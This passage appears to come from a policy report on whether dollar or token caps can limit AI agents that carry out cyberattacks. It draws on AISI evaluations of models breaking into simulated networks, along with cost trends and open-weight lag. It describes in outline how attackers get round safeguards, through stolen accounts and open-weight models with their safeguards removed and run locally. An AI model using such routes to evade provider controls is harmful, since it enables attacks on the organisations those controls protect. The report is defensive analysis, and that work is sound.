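The model's provider can cap that account, but an attacker may use a stolen one. The thief who ran up $82,314 on a Mexican startup's Google key spent enough to pay for about 490 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Safeguards are probably more useful here than a cap, because they can block a harmful request of any size. According to Thesis9, OpenAI gives only approved users access to the version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer cyber requests. AISI's results don't show how well the public version would perform.

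Safeguards and account caps don't reliably stop attackers who use open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, remove the safeguards and run them on their own machines, without an account that a provider could cap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

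GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models continued to trail by the same gap, one could match it between March and June 2027. This is a rough estimate because AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability. A company that relies on attackers having small budgets or restricted models may still have only months to improve its defences.

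### Falling prices and fixed caps

The research group Epoch AI has measured how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the average at 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

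If attacks became cheaper at that rate, the $168 network attack would cost about $13 after one year. This is only an illustration, because Epoch measured the trend on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and none in cybersecurity.

The rate also varies a lot. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when models have just reached it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold. The table applies four of these rates to the two attacks, with each rate held constant.

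| Yearly fall in cost | Cost of the $168 attack after a year | Time until the $100,000 discovery costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | $2 | 6 months |
| 13-fold | $13 | 11 months |
| 4.7-fold | $36 | 18 months |
| 3.2-fold | $52 | 2 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a $10,000 cap that would have stopped the HAWK work in 2026 would allow it within two years. If costs fall by a factor of *f* each year, a cap of *B* dollars has to fall to *B* / *f*^*t* after *t* years to block the same work. At Epoch's average rate, a $10,000 cap would need to drop to about $5,300 after three months and under $800 after a year.

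The cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Two models from one company are too few to establish a trend, but the drop shows how quickly a dollar limit can become outdated.

Much of the fall that Epoch measured comes from switching to newer models. An owner who fixes both the budget and the model can therefore review the cap less often, but still needs to do so when the agent changes models or the provider cuts its prices. A cap on a whole account is riskier in this respect because anyone with access may be able to choose a newer model.

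### Counting tokens instead of dollars

A token cap doesn't loosen when the price per token falls, and it isn't affected by the large price differences between models. AISI compared the cost of using 100 million tokens to attack an older simulated network.

| Model | Cost of 100 million tokens | Tokens for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | 118 million |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | 217 million |
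| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 8.4 billion |

A $100 cap therefore allows about 70 times as many tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro as with either Opus model. A token cap would allow the same number with each model, but some models accomplish more with those tokens than others. With the same token allowance, GLM-5.2 got as far through the network as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress.

Better models may also need fewer tokens for the same job. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's and cost less than half as much. This suggests it used fewer tokens, although price differences could explain part of the saving. A token cap that would have stopped the older model might therefore let the newer one finish. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't break into fully hardened targets, so good defences can still stop a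 model when a cap doesn't.

Tokens are a steadier unit than dollars while the model stays the same, but an owner should reset either kind of cap when changing models. The best starting point for a cap is what the agent's normal work requires, since nobody can list the cost of every possible attack. If tasks usually cost $2, a limit of $10 per task leaves plenty of room and would probably have stopped every successful run on Zero Energy.

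After a 13-fold fall in costs, the fastest of those runs would cost about $4 and fit within the $10 limit. The agent's usual tasks would cost about 15 cents, so the owner could lower the limit to 77 cents without blocking any of them. Lowering the limit becomes harder if the owner has used the savings to give the agent longer, more difficult tasks, because a budget large enough for those may also be large enough for an attack.
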